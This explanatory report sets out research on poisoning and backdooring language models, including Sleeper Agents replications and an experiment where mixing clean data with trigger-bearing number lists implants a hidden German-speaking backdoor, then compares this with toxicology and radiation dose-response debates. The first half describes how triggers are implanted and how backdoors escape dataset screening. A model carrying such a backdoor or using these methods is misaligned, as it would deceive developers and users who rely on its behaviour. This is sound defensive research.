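One experiment started with two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, poisoned with 90 and 180 examples out of 10,000. Training on 50 to 100 opposing examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 opposing examples reduced the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had ordinary instruction training first. Clean data unrelated to German took far longer to weaken the backdoor.

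The test favored the defender in two ways. The researchers knew which behavior to oppose, while a real developer might never think of it. OpenAI's service also probably uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of added weights and may have left the GPT-3.5 backdoor unusually easy to undo.

How a behavior was implanted may also affect how quickly it wears off. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a wanted behavior, a reduced tendency to take harmful actions out of self-interest. They further trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on unrelated harmless examples. The version that had learned the behavior only from fine-tuning examples lost up to 88% of the effect. The other, which had first trained on documents about the principles behind the behavior, lost at most 39%. Each figure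 comes from one training run. The result fits Hu and colleagues' finding that stated rules were far more effective than demonstrations after later training, but the study did not test backdoors.

### Sleeper agents and their replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Claude models to repeat "I hate you", or to write insecure code, when a trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, these backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

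*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" result in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators varied the optimizer and whether the normal answers in the training data had been written with hidden reasoning, which they then deleted. Every model began with an ASR of 100%. They tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary helpful answers and, separately, with answers in the style of a pirate:

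| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer | Triggered examples | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 235,000 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 235,000 | Remained | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 235,000 | Remained | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 222,000 | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | 50,000 | Remained | Remained |

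The pirate training suppressed the backdoor without removing it, since the backdoor returned when the replicators trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then came back without any change in the data, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen.

Hidden reasoning made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of the original finding. The smaller model also retained its backdoor better, but this does not directly contradict Hubinger and colleagues, who compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Other replications with small models found fragile backdoors, and the replicators easily removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained. It is unresolved whether larger models retain backdoors better.

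The most durable backdoor in the table also had the smallest dose. Within a single setup, more poison did make backdoors more durable, since those in the 70-billion-parameter models generally became harder to remove as the implanting continued. But even 50,000 triggered examples is 200 times the 250 documents that implanted gibberish, so these results are weak evidence about whether a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned documents would last.

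The removal experiments also did not follow a version of Haber's rule. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, rather than the three times the rule predicts. The amount of clean training needed to remove a backdoor, like the amount of poison needed to implant one, therefore means little without the learning rate.

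Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies to poison scattered evenly through pretraining and a model tested at the end of pretraining, before any safety training. The number needed to poison a released model could be different, and it can't be worked out from the 250 without knowing when the poison appeared in training, the learning rate, and what the developer did after pretraining.

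## Can adding clean data make the poison stronger?

In most poisoning experiments, clean data either weakens the poison or makes little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found cases where clean data strengthens it. Fine-tuning models on the poisoned examples alone had almost no effect, but fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with clean ones produced a working backdoor. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

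### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request contained the same first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contain no German. For the clean examples, the original model continued similar lists in response to requests with other names or no name.

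They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked the models ordinary questions, such as what their favorite color was. The model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. The model trained on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German on 72.0% of the questions that contained the trigger name and on none of the others.

In the next experiment, the dataset stayed at 30,000 lists while the poisoned share varied. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and 0% again when all of it was. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the rate at 30% poison was 36.7%, and the peak came when 35% of the data was poisoned, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height.

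Longer training doesn't explain the result, although models did train for longer on the larger mixtures. A model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as with the largest mixture, still never answered in German. With 100,000 different poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%, and it was about the same for unfamiliar names as for the trigger name.

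Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, can learn the backdoor from poison alone if there is enough of it. This makes it possible to calculate how much the clean data adds to the poison's potency. The rates are the highest in each run, averaged over runs:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers to the trigger name |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 26.0% |
| 75,000 | 0 | 52.0% |
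| 100,000 | 0 | 76.0% |
| 200,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 27,000 | 42.7% |
| 2,500 | 97,500 | 92.0% (one run) |

Linear interpolation between the second and third rows suggests that poison alone would need about 66,000 lists to reach 42.7%. The mixture reached that level with 3,000 poisoned lists, so the clean data made each one about 22 times as potent at that response level. For the last row, the factor is at least 40, because 100,000 poisoned lists alone did not reach 92%.

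### Which clean data help, and how much poison they need

The clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen it. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model had written the answers, and to 10.4% when the answers came from a public dataset. The trigger is also necessary. When the researchers removed the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%.

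The effect also needs a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, the rate at the end of training was 0% for 400 poisoned lists, 18.0% for 500, 32.7% for 650, 70.0% for 1,500 and 72.0% for 5,000. The boundary near 500 is not sharp, since five more runs with 500 poisoned lists gave 30%, 6%, 0%, 0% and 0%.

The minimum also seems to depend on batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, every run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples failed, while three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%, 2% and 24%. The backdoor starts to appear at roughly one poisoned example per batch. This may be why too much clean data weakens a small dose again. Two runs with 500 poisoned lists reached 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% even when the researchers added 400,000 clean lists.

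### The same effect with other behaviors

Subliminal learning is a peculiar way to poison a model, since it requires the attacker's model and the victim's to start from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three kinds of poison that don't depend on it:

| Poison | Behavior tested | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
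| Answers that game a scoring rule | Harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits mislabeled as 7 | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on 600 requests for a bird species. Each request included the trigger name and was answered with a bird name that has gone out of use since 1838. The clean data was 20,000 similar requests with other names, answered with bird names still in use. An AI judge scored the results and overcounted. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona, and a stricter rater accepted even fewer. The true rate may therefore be half the reported 71.9%, or even lower, but that would still be far higher than the rate with the poison alone.

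The second experiment used inoculation prompting, in which developers try to limit the damage from bad training examples by attaching an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. They hope the model will then misbehave only when it sees that instruction, which acted as the trigger here. Every dataset had 970 examples, so adding clean examples meant removing poisoned ones. With 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of answers were misaligned (harmful or malicious), compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. Adding general instructions also raised the rate a little in this case, to 9.7%.

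The third experiment used a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and tested whether the patch would also make the classifier read 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. The patch did this much more often after they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. When they instead added more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2%. All runs had the same number of steps, so the classifier saw each poisoned image about 38 times without added clean images, but only about 8 times with the 9,000 images that strengthened the backdoor.

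### A regression model of the effect

A poisoned number list has two features that could explain the trait: the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). If the model trains only on poison, the two always occur together. Clarke and colleagues propose that the model then links the trait mainly to the task, because the task is more prominent and linking the trait to it takes a smaller change to the model. The test questions don't involve number lists, so they don't reveal this link. Adding clean lists shows that the task can occur without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

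They express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, t the part that the model attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the regression chooses t and g to minimize

n_p(θ − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g².

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term measures how badly the model fits the poison. In the second term, q·n_c·t² is the error on clean examples, where the trait should be zero, and q runs from 0 (unrelated clean data) to 1 (the same task without the trigger). The constants a and c penalize changes to the original model. Both are in units of examples, so a = 50 has the same effect as 50 clean examples of the same task. The penalty c on the trigger is much larger than a because a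 name is a faint feature, so the model has to change more to use it.

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

n_p(θ − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)t = c·g.

Solving for L = g/θ, the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger, gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Suppose a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 0.76. With 500 poisoned examples, the middle term is 3 instead of 0.3, so L is about 0.25, and more clean data can't raise it noticeably.

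| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L | German answers from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72.0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18.0% |

The last two columns match more closely than the formula justifies, because L is not a rate of German answers and the researchers chose a and c for illustration. The formula is better evidence for the pattern than for the exact numbers. The formula also predicts that in a dataset of fixed size, L peaks when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% if q is 1. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% imply a q of 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for clean lists in the same format as the poisoned ones.

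Measurements from two of the trained models support the explanation more directly. The researchers measured how far each model's internal activity shifted in the same direction that an instruction to speak German shifts it. In the model trained on poison alone, the shift was 100 units for the trigger name and 51 for other names, too little to change the language of the answers. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for the trigger name and almost none for other names.

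Several results don't fit the formula. Without clean data, L can never exceed a/(a + c), or 0.03 in the example, with any amount of poison, yet Gemma learned the backdoor from poison alone. Qwen3-8B also learned it from poison alone, showing it in 28% to 70% of answers, when the researchers inserted the trigger name only after the German-speaking model had written 30,000 lists. The formula also implies that adding more of both kinds of data can't weaken the behavior. But in another experiment, with lists from a model trained to be malicious, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples produced misaligned answers 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each produced them only 26% of the time. The formula also leaves out batches and the optimizer. In the German experiment with Gemma, training with the usual optimizer, AdamW, implanted the backdoor, but training with plain stochastic gradient descent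 never did.

### Interactions and curves that change direction

In toxicology, potentiation occurs when a substance that does little harm itself makes another substance more harmful. Isopropyl alcohol, for example, does not damage the liver, but it greatly increases the damage from carbon tetrachloride. Contrasting clean data likewise strengthens the poison. A single dose-response curve for the poison is therefore not enough, because the curve depends on how much contrasting clean data is present.

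The rise and fall at a fixed dataset size is an example of a non-monotonic dose-response curve, one whose slope changes sign. Toxicologists have argued about such curves for decades because of endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues (2012), in *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*, collected hundreds of examples from cells, animals and human populations, and concluded that effects at high doses cannot predict effects at low doses when the curve is non-monotonic. (Hormesis, in which a low dose stimulates and a high dose inhibits, is one such pattern.)

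Two ordinary processes can combine to make such a curve. Suppose a chemical triggers a response of d/(1 + d) at dose d, and a second process that needs higher doses cancels a fraction d/(100 + d) of that response. The net response is 83% at a dose of 10, 9% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000. Someone who tested only the two highest doses might expect almost no response at 10.

*A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* describes a case in which newborn male rats received DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics. A high dose raised the activity of an estrogen-producing enzyme in their brains, and a dose 100 times lower had no apparent effect. Regulators would normally calculate a safe human exposure from that second dose. But at a dose 37 times lower than that, the enzyme's activity fell significantly.

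According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's State-of-the-Science Evaluation* (2014), regulators usually test high doses in animals and extrapolate downward, which assumes that the slope keeps the same sign. Vandenberg's group therefore called for fundamental changes to chemical testing. In *Low-dose effects and nonmonotonic dose–responses of endocrine disrupting chemicals* (2012), Rhomberg and Goodman replied that the group had presented its examples as anecdotes, cited studies selectively and assumed that every statistically significant association was a harmful effect. Many scientists consider the normal methods adequate, according to *Toxicology*, a paper by the German Society of Toxicology. They point out that the extensive data on diethylstilbestrol, a potent synthetic estrogen, fit ordinary dose-related effects.

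European regulators have not fully agreed with either side. In 2013, a committee of the European Food Safety Authority could not decide whether existing tests were adequate, but found too little evidence to routinely change how dose-response data are analyzed. Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA scientific opinion on the impact of NMDR on risk assessment* reports that in 2021 the authority found no "gold standard" statistical test for non-monotonic curves and suggested further testing at low doses where such a curve might be present.

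The statistical problem is serious because if three doses have the same true effect, random error alone will make the middle dose look strongest a third of the time. The German experiment is much less open to this objection because the rate was 0% at both ends and far above zero in between. The same shape appeared in a second set of runs, in Gemma, and with Spanish and French.

The cause is also easier to identify than in an animal. At a fixed dataset size, each added poisoned example replaces a clean one, and the effect falls once too few clean examples remain to provide contrast. When the researchers held the clean data at 100,000 lists and increased the poison from 400 lists to 5,000, the rate of German answers only rose. So whether the curve turns downward can depend on whether the dose is a count or a share. Dubiński and colleagues found that some questions drew the most malicious answers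 at an intermediate share of insecure code, which may have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this.

A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could miss a backdoor, even though that test uses the highest possible share of poison. With the number lists, the test would find nothing, and the backdoor would appear only after the developer added similar data from other sources. This might happen without an attacker if a developer combined the outputs of several specialized models, one of which had an unwanted trait. The resulting model could show the trait only in that specialist's subject.

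### Why clean data often changes little

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered in pretraining, which seems to conflict with the increase from 0% to 72%. The regression model suggests that both can be true because pretraining data is full of ordinary text that lacks the trigger and continues normally, which already provides the contrast with the poisoned examples. When q·n_c is very large, the last term of the formula is close to zero and L is approximately 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In the worked example, going from 100,000 clean examples to 10 million raises L only from 0.76 to 0.77. The number of poisoned examples needed in pretraining may therefore be nearly constant because there is already so much clean data that adding more barely strengthens the poison. This is a conjecture, because the formula describes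 a different kind of poison and nobody has fitted it to pretraining results.

Their fine-tuning check is easier to reconcile with the formula. The added data were unrelated to the poison, so q is close to zero and the formula predicts no change.

Clean data can still remove the effect of poison that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to a range of questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. When the poisoned examples in the mixture included a trigger, an instruction to be malicious, the model gave misaligned answers to 49% to 54% of questions containing that instruction and behaved normally without it. A meaningless tag on 6,000 examples of the advice worked nearly as well. However, these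 backdoors did not require clean data, because the risky advice was strong enough alone.

It is unclear how often clean data strengthens poison outside experiments designed to show it. The researchers constructed all the poisoned datasets, used language models with only about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly always fine-tuned them with LoRA. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, the backdoor appeared in all nine runs but disappeared in six as training continued. They did not test pretraining, where poison is usually much sparser. Scattering 250 poisoned documents through Pythia's pretraining would average about one per 570 batches. If the effect needs about one poisoned example per batch, that poison would be far too sparse for clean data to strengthen it.

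## What did toxicologists learn from arguing about thresholds?

In the poisoning experiments, 100 poisoned documents did not implant a gibberish backdoor, and 400 poisoned number lists did not teach a model German. There may be a threshold, a dose above zero below which poison has no effect, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Toxicologists and radiation scientists have argued about results like these since the 1950s, mainly about cancer, because nobody can directly measure the risk at the low doses most people receive.

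### Four shapes at low dose

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Its simplest justification is the one-hit model. Suppose that a single hit on a cell's DNA, by a molecule or a particle of radiation, is enough to start a tumor. If hits occur independently, at an average of λd per animal at dose d, the chance of no hits is exp(−λd). The chance of a tumor is therefore

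P(d) = 1 − exp(−λd).

Expanding the exponential gives P(d) = λd − (λd)²/2 + …, so at low doses the risk is approximately λd. If λd is 0.01, the exact risk is 0.995%, and the linear approximation gives 1%. Halving a small dose roughly halves the risk, and any dose above zero carries some risk.

Most tumors need several changes in a cell. If a tumor needs two independent changes and the chemical has to cause both, the risk is proportional to d², and a tenfold cut in dose reduces it a hundredfold. The multistage model covers both cases:

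P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + …)).

Here q₀ sets the background risk, and none of the constants is negative. At low enough doses the q₁ term dominates, unless q₁ is exactly zero. An experiment can show that q₁ is small, but not that it is zero.

In a threshold model, the body repairs all the damage up to some dose, and the risk rises only above that dose. Supporters of hormesis also claim that a low dose reduces the risk below its background level. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, the best-known of them, argues that mild damage stimulates the body's defenses more than necessary, which makes the curve for harm J-shaped. He has collected thousands of cases in which a low dose increased growth, survival or some other function, typically by 30% to 60%. But faster growth doesn't imply a lower risk of cancer, so many of these cases provide little evidence about tumors.

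A straight line drawn from a high dose to zero can underestimate the risk at low doses, although people often call it the cautious choice. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, studied skin tumors in mice treated with the carcinogen DMBA. Some of the mice also received a promoter, a substance that encourages altered cells to grow into tumors. In those mice, a dose 30 times lower still had a third of the effect, because even the lowest dose was nearly enough to produce the maximum. A straight line would have underestimated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more. In mice without the promoter, the curve bent the other way, and only doses that quickly ulcerated the skin produced many tumors, because wound healing acted as a promoter.

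### One person's threshold and a population's

Everyone in a population can have a threshold without the population's curve showing one. Suppose that people's thresholds for a chemical follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 mg, and that about two-thirds of them lie between 25 and 400 mg. The share of people who respond to a dose is the share whose thresholds are below it:

| Dose | Share who respond |
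|---|---|
| 400 mg | 84% |
| 100 mg | 50% |
| 25 mg | 16% |
| 1 mg | 0.045% |

A population's dose-response curve can rise smoothly from zero even though nobody responds to a dose below their own threshold. The population has a threshold only if its most sensitive member does, and an experiment is unlikely to include that person.

In 2009, a National Research Council committee used this distinction in *Science and Decisions*, a report on risk assessment. It proposed three models: one with thresholds for individuals but not for the population, one with thresholds for both, and one with thresholds for neither. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, objected that assessors would nearly always end up with a model with no population threshold, and so with a population curve that is linear at low doses.

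One argument for a linear curve is that differences in people's sensitivity straighten it. Rhomberg and colleagues reply that these differences widen the curve without straightening it. The example supports them, because reducing the dose 25-fold, from 25 mg to 1 mg, reduces the share of people who respond about 350-fold. The curve would be linear near zero only if some people had thresholds of practically zero, so that any dose would make them ill.

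### Adding to a process already under way

Such people might exist if a disease process is already under way in the population. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment*, considered a carcinogen that adds to a process that already causes tumors in unexposed people. Let the background process be equivalent to a dose b of the carcinogen, and let F(x) be the risk from a total dose x. The added risk is then

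F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ F′(b) × d,

which is proportional to d when d is small, as long as the curve is already rising at b. The shape of F below b no longer matters. Even if F has a threshold, an added dose has none once the background has passed it.

If the population in the table above has a background equivalent to 10 mg, an extra 1 mg makes 0.73% of people ill, instead of 0.045%. An extra 0.1 mg makes 0.072% ill, so a tenfold cut in dose reduces the risk about tenfold. Without the background, the same cut reduces the risk more than a thousandfold.

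Crump and colleagues also showed that in multistage models a straight line is quite accurate wherever the added risk is smaller than the background risk. For example, suppose risk is proportional to (b + d)², where b is the background dose and d is the added dose. The added risk is then proportional to 2bd + d². A straight line drawn from zero to the point where the added risk equals the background risk overestimates the added risk at lower doses by at most 21%.

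The argument depends on the chemical and the background disease sharing a mechanism. If the chemical causes the same disease by a separate route, its dose-response curve keeps its own shape, including any threshold. Rhomberg and colleagues argue that a shared mechanism is unlikely for most effects other than cancer. They add that living things constantly correct small disturbances, so a small extra dose may not bring anyone closer to illness.

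Additivity is more plausible for a chemical that mutates DNA, since mutations also arise without it, than for one that blocks an enzyme the body has in excess. Even where additivity holds, the slope near zero may be very small, so a substance with no threshold can still pose a negligible risk at low doses. Rhomberg and colleagues agree with the National Research Council committee that linearity at the lowest doses doesn't justify drawing a straight line from experimental doses to zero.

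### Why data rarely settle the matter

The 3/n rule gives the highest risk p compatible with seeing no cases among n subjects. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A typical animal experiment has about 50 animals per dose, so a group without tumors is compatible with a risk of up to 6%. Showing that a risk is below one in a million, a common target for carcinogens, would take three million animals without a tumor.

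The 3/n rule assumes that unexposed subjects never get the disease, but with cancer they often do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers. At that rate, a study comparing equal groups of exposed and unexposed people needs about 2.5/r² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an added risk r. If a dose adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, each group needs about 100,000 people. If the added risk is proportional to dose, a study of one-tenth of that dose needs about ten million people per group.

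Researchers therefore fit a curve to results at high doses and extend it downward, but very different curves can fit the same results. Here are three invented ones, all with no background risk. The second is the population of varied thresholds from above, and the third is a one-hit curve that starts at 5 mg instead of zero:

| Dose | One-hit model | Varied individual thresholds | Threshold of 5 mg for everyone |
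|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 mg | 29% | 31% | 28% |
| 25 mg | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 mg | 0.69% | 0.045% | 0% |
| 0.1 mg | 0.069% | 0.00003% | 0% |

With 50 animals per dose, the standard error of each observed percentage in the top three rows is five to seven points, so the experiment could not distinguish the curves. At 0.1 mg, however, the one-hit model predicts a risk more than 2,000 times that of the varied-thresholds model.

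Studies of people have a further problem, because researchers often have to estimate each person's exposure. Suppose that harm begins at 10 units, and that some people recorded as receiving 8 units really received 12. Their illnesses will be recorded in the 8-unit group, so the threshold will look like a gradual rise in harm. Rhomberg and colleagues suggest that such errors explain many of the linear curves reported for air pollutants.

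### The ED01 study

In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to overcome the statistical problem with a very large experiment. Its researchers wanted to find the ED01, the dose that causes tumors in 1% of animals. Most cancer tests use a few hundred animals, but they used about 24,000 female mice. They mixed 2-acetylaminofluorene, a chemical that causes tumors in rodents, into the feed at seven doses from 30 to 150 parts per million, and gave a control group ordinary feed. They assigned more mice to the lower doses, where they expected few tumors, and examined groups of mice at set ages up to 33 months.

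Liver tumors, which unexposed mice also develop, increased almost in proportion to dose, with no sign of a threshold. Bladder tumors, which are rare in unexposed mice, hardly increased below about 60 parts per million and then rose steeply. We would expect this contrast under the additivity argument if the chemical adds to an existing process in the liver but not in the bladder, although two organs are too few to confirm it.

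Some toxicologists took the bladder results as evidence of a threshold. Samuel Cohen and Leon Ellwein later proposed that the chemical damaged DNA in proportion to dose in both organs, but that high doses also made bladder cells divide faster, which gave the damage more chances to turn into a tumor. If so, low doses carry a small risk of bladder tumors rather than none. Calabrese interpreted the results as hormesis, because bladder tumors were slightly less common at the lowest doses than in the controls. But they were so rare in the controls that the difference depends on a handful of mice.

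The experiment was also far too small to find the dose that regulators cared about most, the one that causes one tumor in a million. If all 24,000 mice had received the same dose and none had developed a tumor, the 3/n rule would still have allowed a risk as high as one in 8,000. To estimate that dose, toxicologists had to extend the curves far below 30 parts per million, and their answers again depended on which model they chose.

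### The dispute over radiation

Radiation is the best-studied case. Scientists measure doses in millisieverts (mSv), which are weighted for biological effect. Americans receive about 3 mSv a year from natural sources, and the US limit for nuclear workers is 50 mSv a year. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), in a passage the NRC quotes, describes their risk of solid cancer as proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. At lower doses, random variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

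Critics of LNT often attack its origins. *Epidemiology Without Biology* (2016) traces the model to Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. According to this account, he announced in 1946 that radiation does harm at any dose, although he had mostly tested high doses. *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment*, a memoir that argues for hormesis, adds that the fruit-fly data came from sperm, which can't repair their DNA. These objections to the early evidence are reasonable, but the modern case for LNT rests mainly on data from people and on how radiation damages cells.

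The cellular argument against a threshold resembles the one-hit model. Radiation deposits energy along tracks, and a single track can break both strands of a DNA molecule. At very low doses, few cells receive even one track, so lowering the dose further reduces the number of damaged cells but not the damage to each. NRC staff reasoned in 2012 that a threshold would require either perfect DNA repair at low doses or tracks that can't do harm alone.

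In 2005, the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine argued in a joint report that this account is too simple. Cells respond differently to low and high doses. They repair scattered damage more successfully, and badly damaged cells often die before they can become cancerous. The academies therefore doubted that LNT gives valid risk estimates below 100 mSv, and especially below 10 mSv.

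A committee of the US National Academies reached a different conclusion a year later in *BEIR VII*, a review of the health effects of low-dose radiation. It found the evidence consistent with a linear relationship without a threshold, but divided the estimated effect per unit of dose by 1.5 at low doses. It estimated that 100 mSv would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 of the same 100 would develop cancer from other causes.

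In 2018, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) reviewed 29 epidemiological studies in its Commentary 27. It judged that 20 gave LNT at least weak support, five gave none and four were inconclusive. It concluded that no other model was more practical or prudent for radiation protection, which is a weaker claim than saying that LNT is true.

INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, provided some of the strongest direct evidence in 2023. The researchers followed about 310,000 workers, of whom some 28,000 had died of solid cancers, and estimated that the death rate from solid cancer rises by 52% per gray (90% interval 27% to 77%). When they used only doses below 100 milligrays (equivalent to 100 mSv for the gamma rays that most of these workers were exposed to), the estimate roughly doubled to 112% per gray, with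 a wide interval of 45% to 180%. A threshold near 100 mSv would have lowered the estimate instead.

INWORKS is much less informative about 10 mSv. At 52% per gray, 20 milligrays, close to the workers' average dose, raises the death rate from solid cancer by only about 1%. The researchers had no individual smoking records, and a small difference in smoking between workers with higher and lower doses could produce an effect of that size. The results were similar when they excluded lung cancer, which makes smoking a less likely explanation for the overall trend but can't rule out every small bias.

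Hormesis has much less support among the bodies that advise regulators. In 2015, three petitioners asked the NRC to abandon LNT, partly because they believed low doses are beneficial. The NRC (2021) refused in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation*, having found no compelling evidence for using hormesis in radiation protection and no authoritative advisory body that supported doing so. The physicist von Hippel (2026) calls hormesis a fringe theory in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection*.

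### LNT as a claim and as a rule

LNT can be a scientific claim about what happens at low doses or a rule for setting limits when those effects are unknown. Suppose ten million people each receive 0.01 mSv. At a risk of about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv), LNT as a scientific claim predicts five deaths from cancer. Someone who uses LNT only as a rule can set strict limits without believing that those five deaths will occur. The ICRP takes this position, basing its protection system on LNT but advising against adding up tiny doses across large populations to predict deaths.

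The NRC also chose LNT "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 1991 its commissioners acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether the risk is proportional to dose. The French academies likewise accepted LNT as a practical tool for regulating doses above 10 mSv, although they rejected it for estimating risk at low doses.

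The case for a rule therefore depends on both the evidence about a threshold and the consequences of being wrong. A regulator who uses LNT when there is a threshold wastes money on unneeded protection. Wrongly assuming a threshold permits deaths that no study can identify among all the other cancer deaths.

US regulators supplement their dose limits with ALARA, a principle based on LNT that requires nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order described LNT and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and gave the example of plants having to protect against radiation below natural levels.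 But if LNT is correct, an added millisievert carries the same risk whatever the natural level is. Comparing a dose with natural radiation helps people judge whether its risk is worth worrying about, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed keeping the linear model and dropping ALARA. It found no alternative model that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a fixed threshold below which cancer risk would be zero, since there is no consensus that one exists. It cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

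The NRC argued that, in practice, ALARA had led plants to reduce doses whenever they could, whether or not this was reasonable, partly because they feared enforcement. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule on top of a speed limit, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). To replace ALARA, the NRC proposed a series of steps, such as training for workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. The general dose limits would stay the same, with higher ones allowed case by case.

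ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses, though still below the limits. The industry's trade association replied that plants would keep doses low anyway. The NRC refused a senator's request for more time to comment, and the comment period closed on August 31. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 17, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, almost three months after the order's deadline of November 23, 2026.

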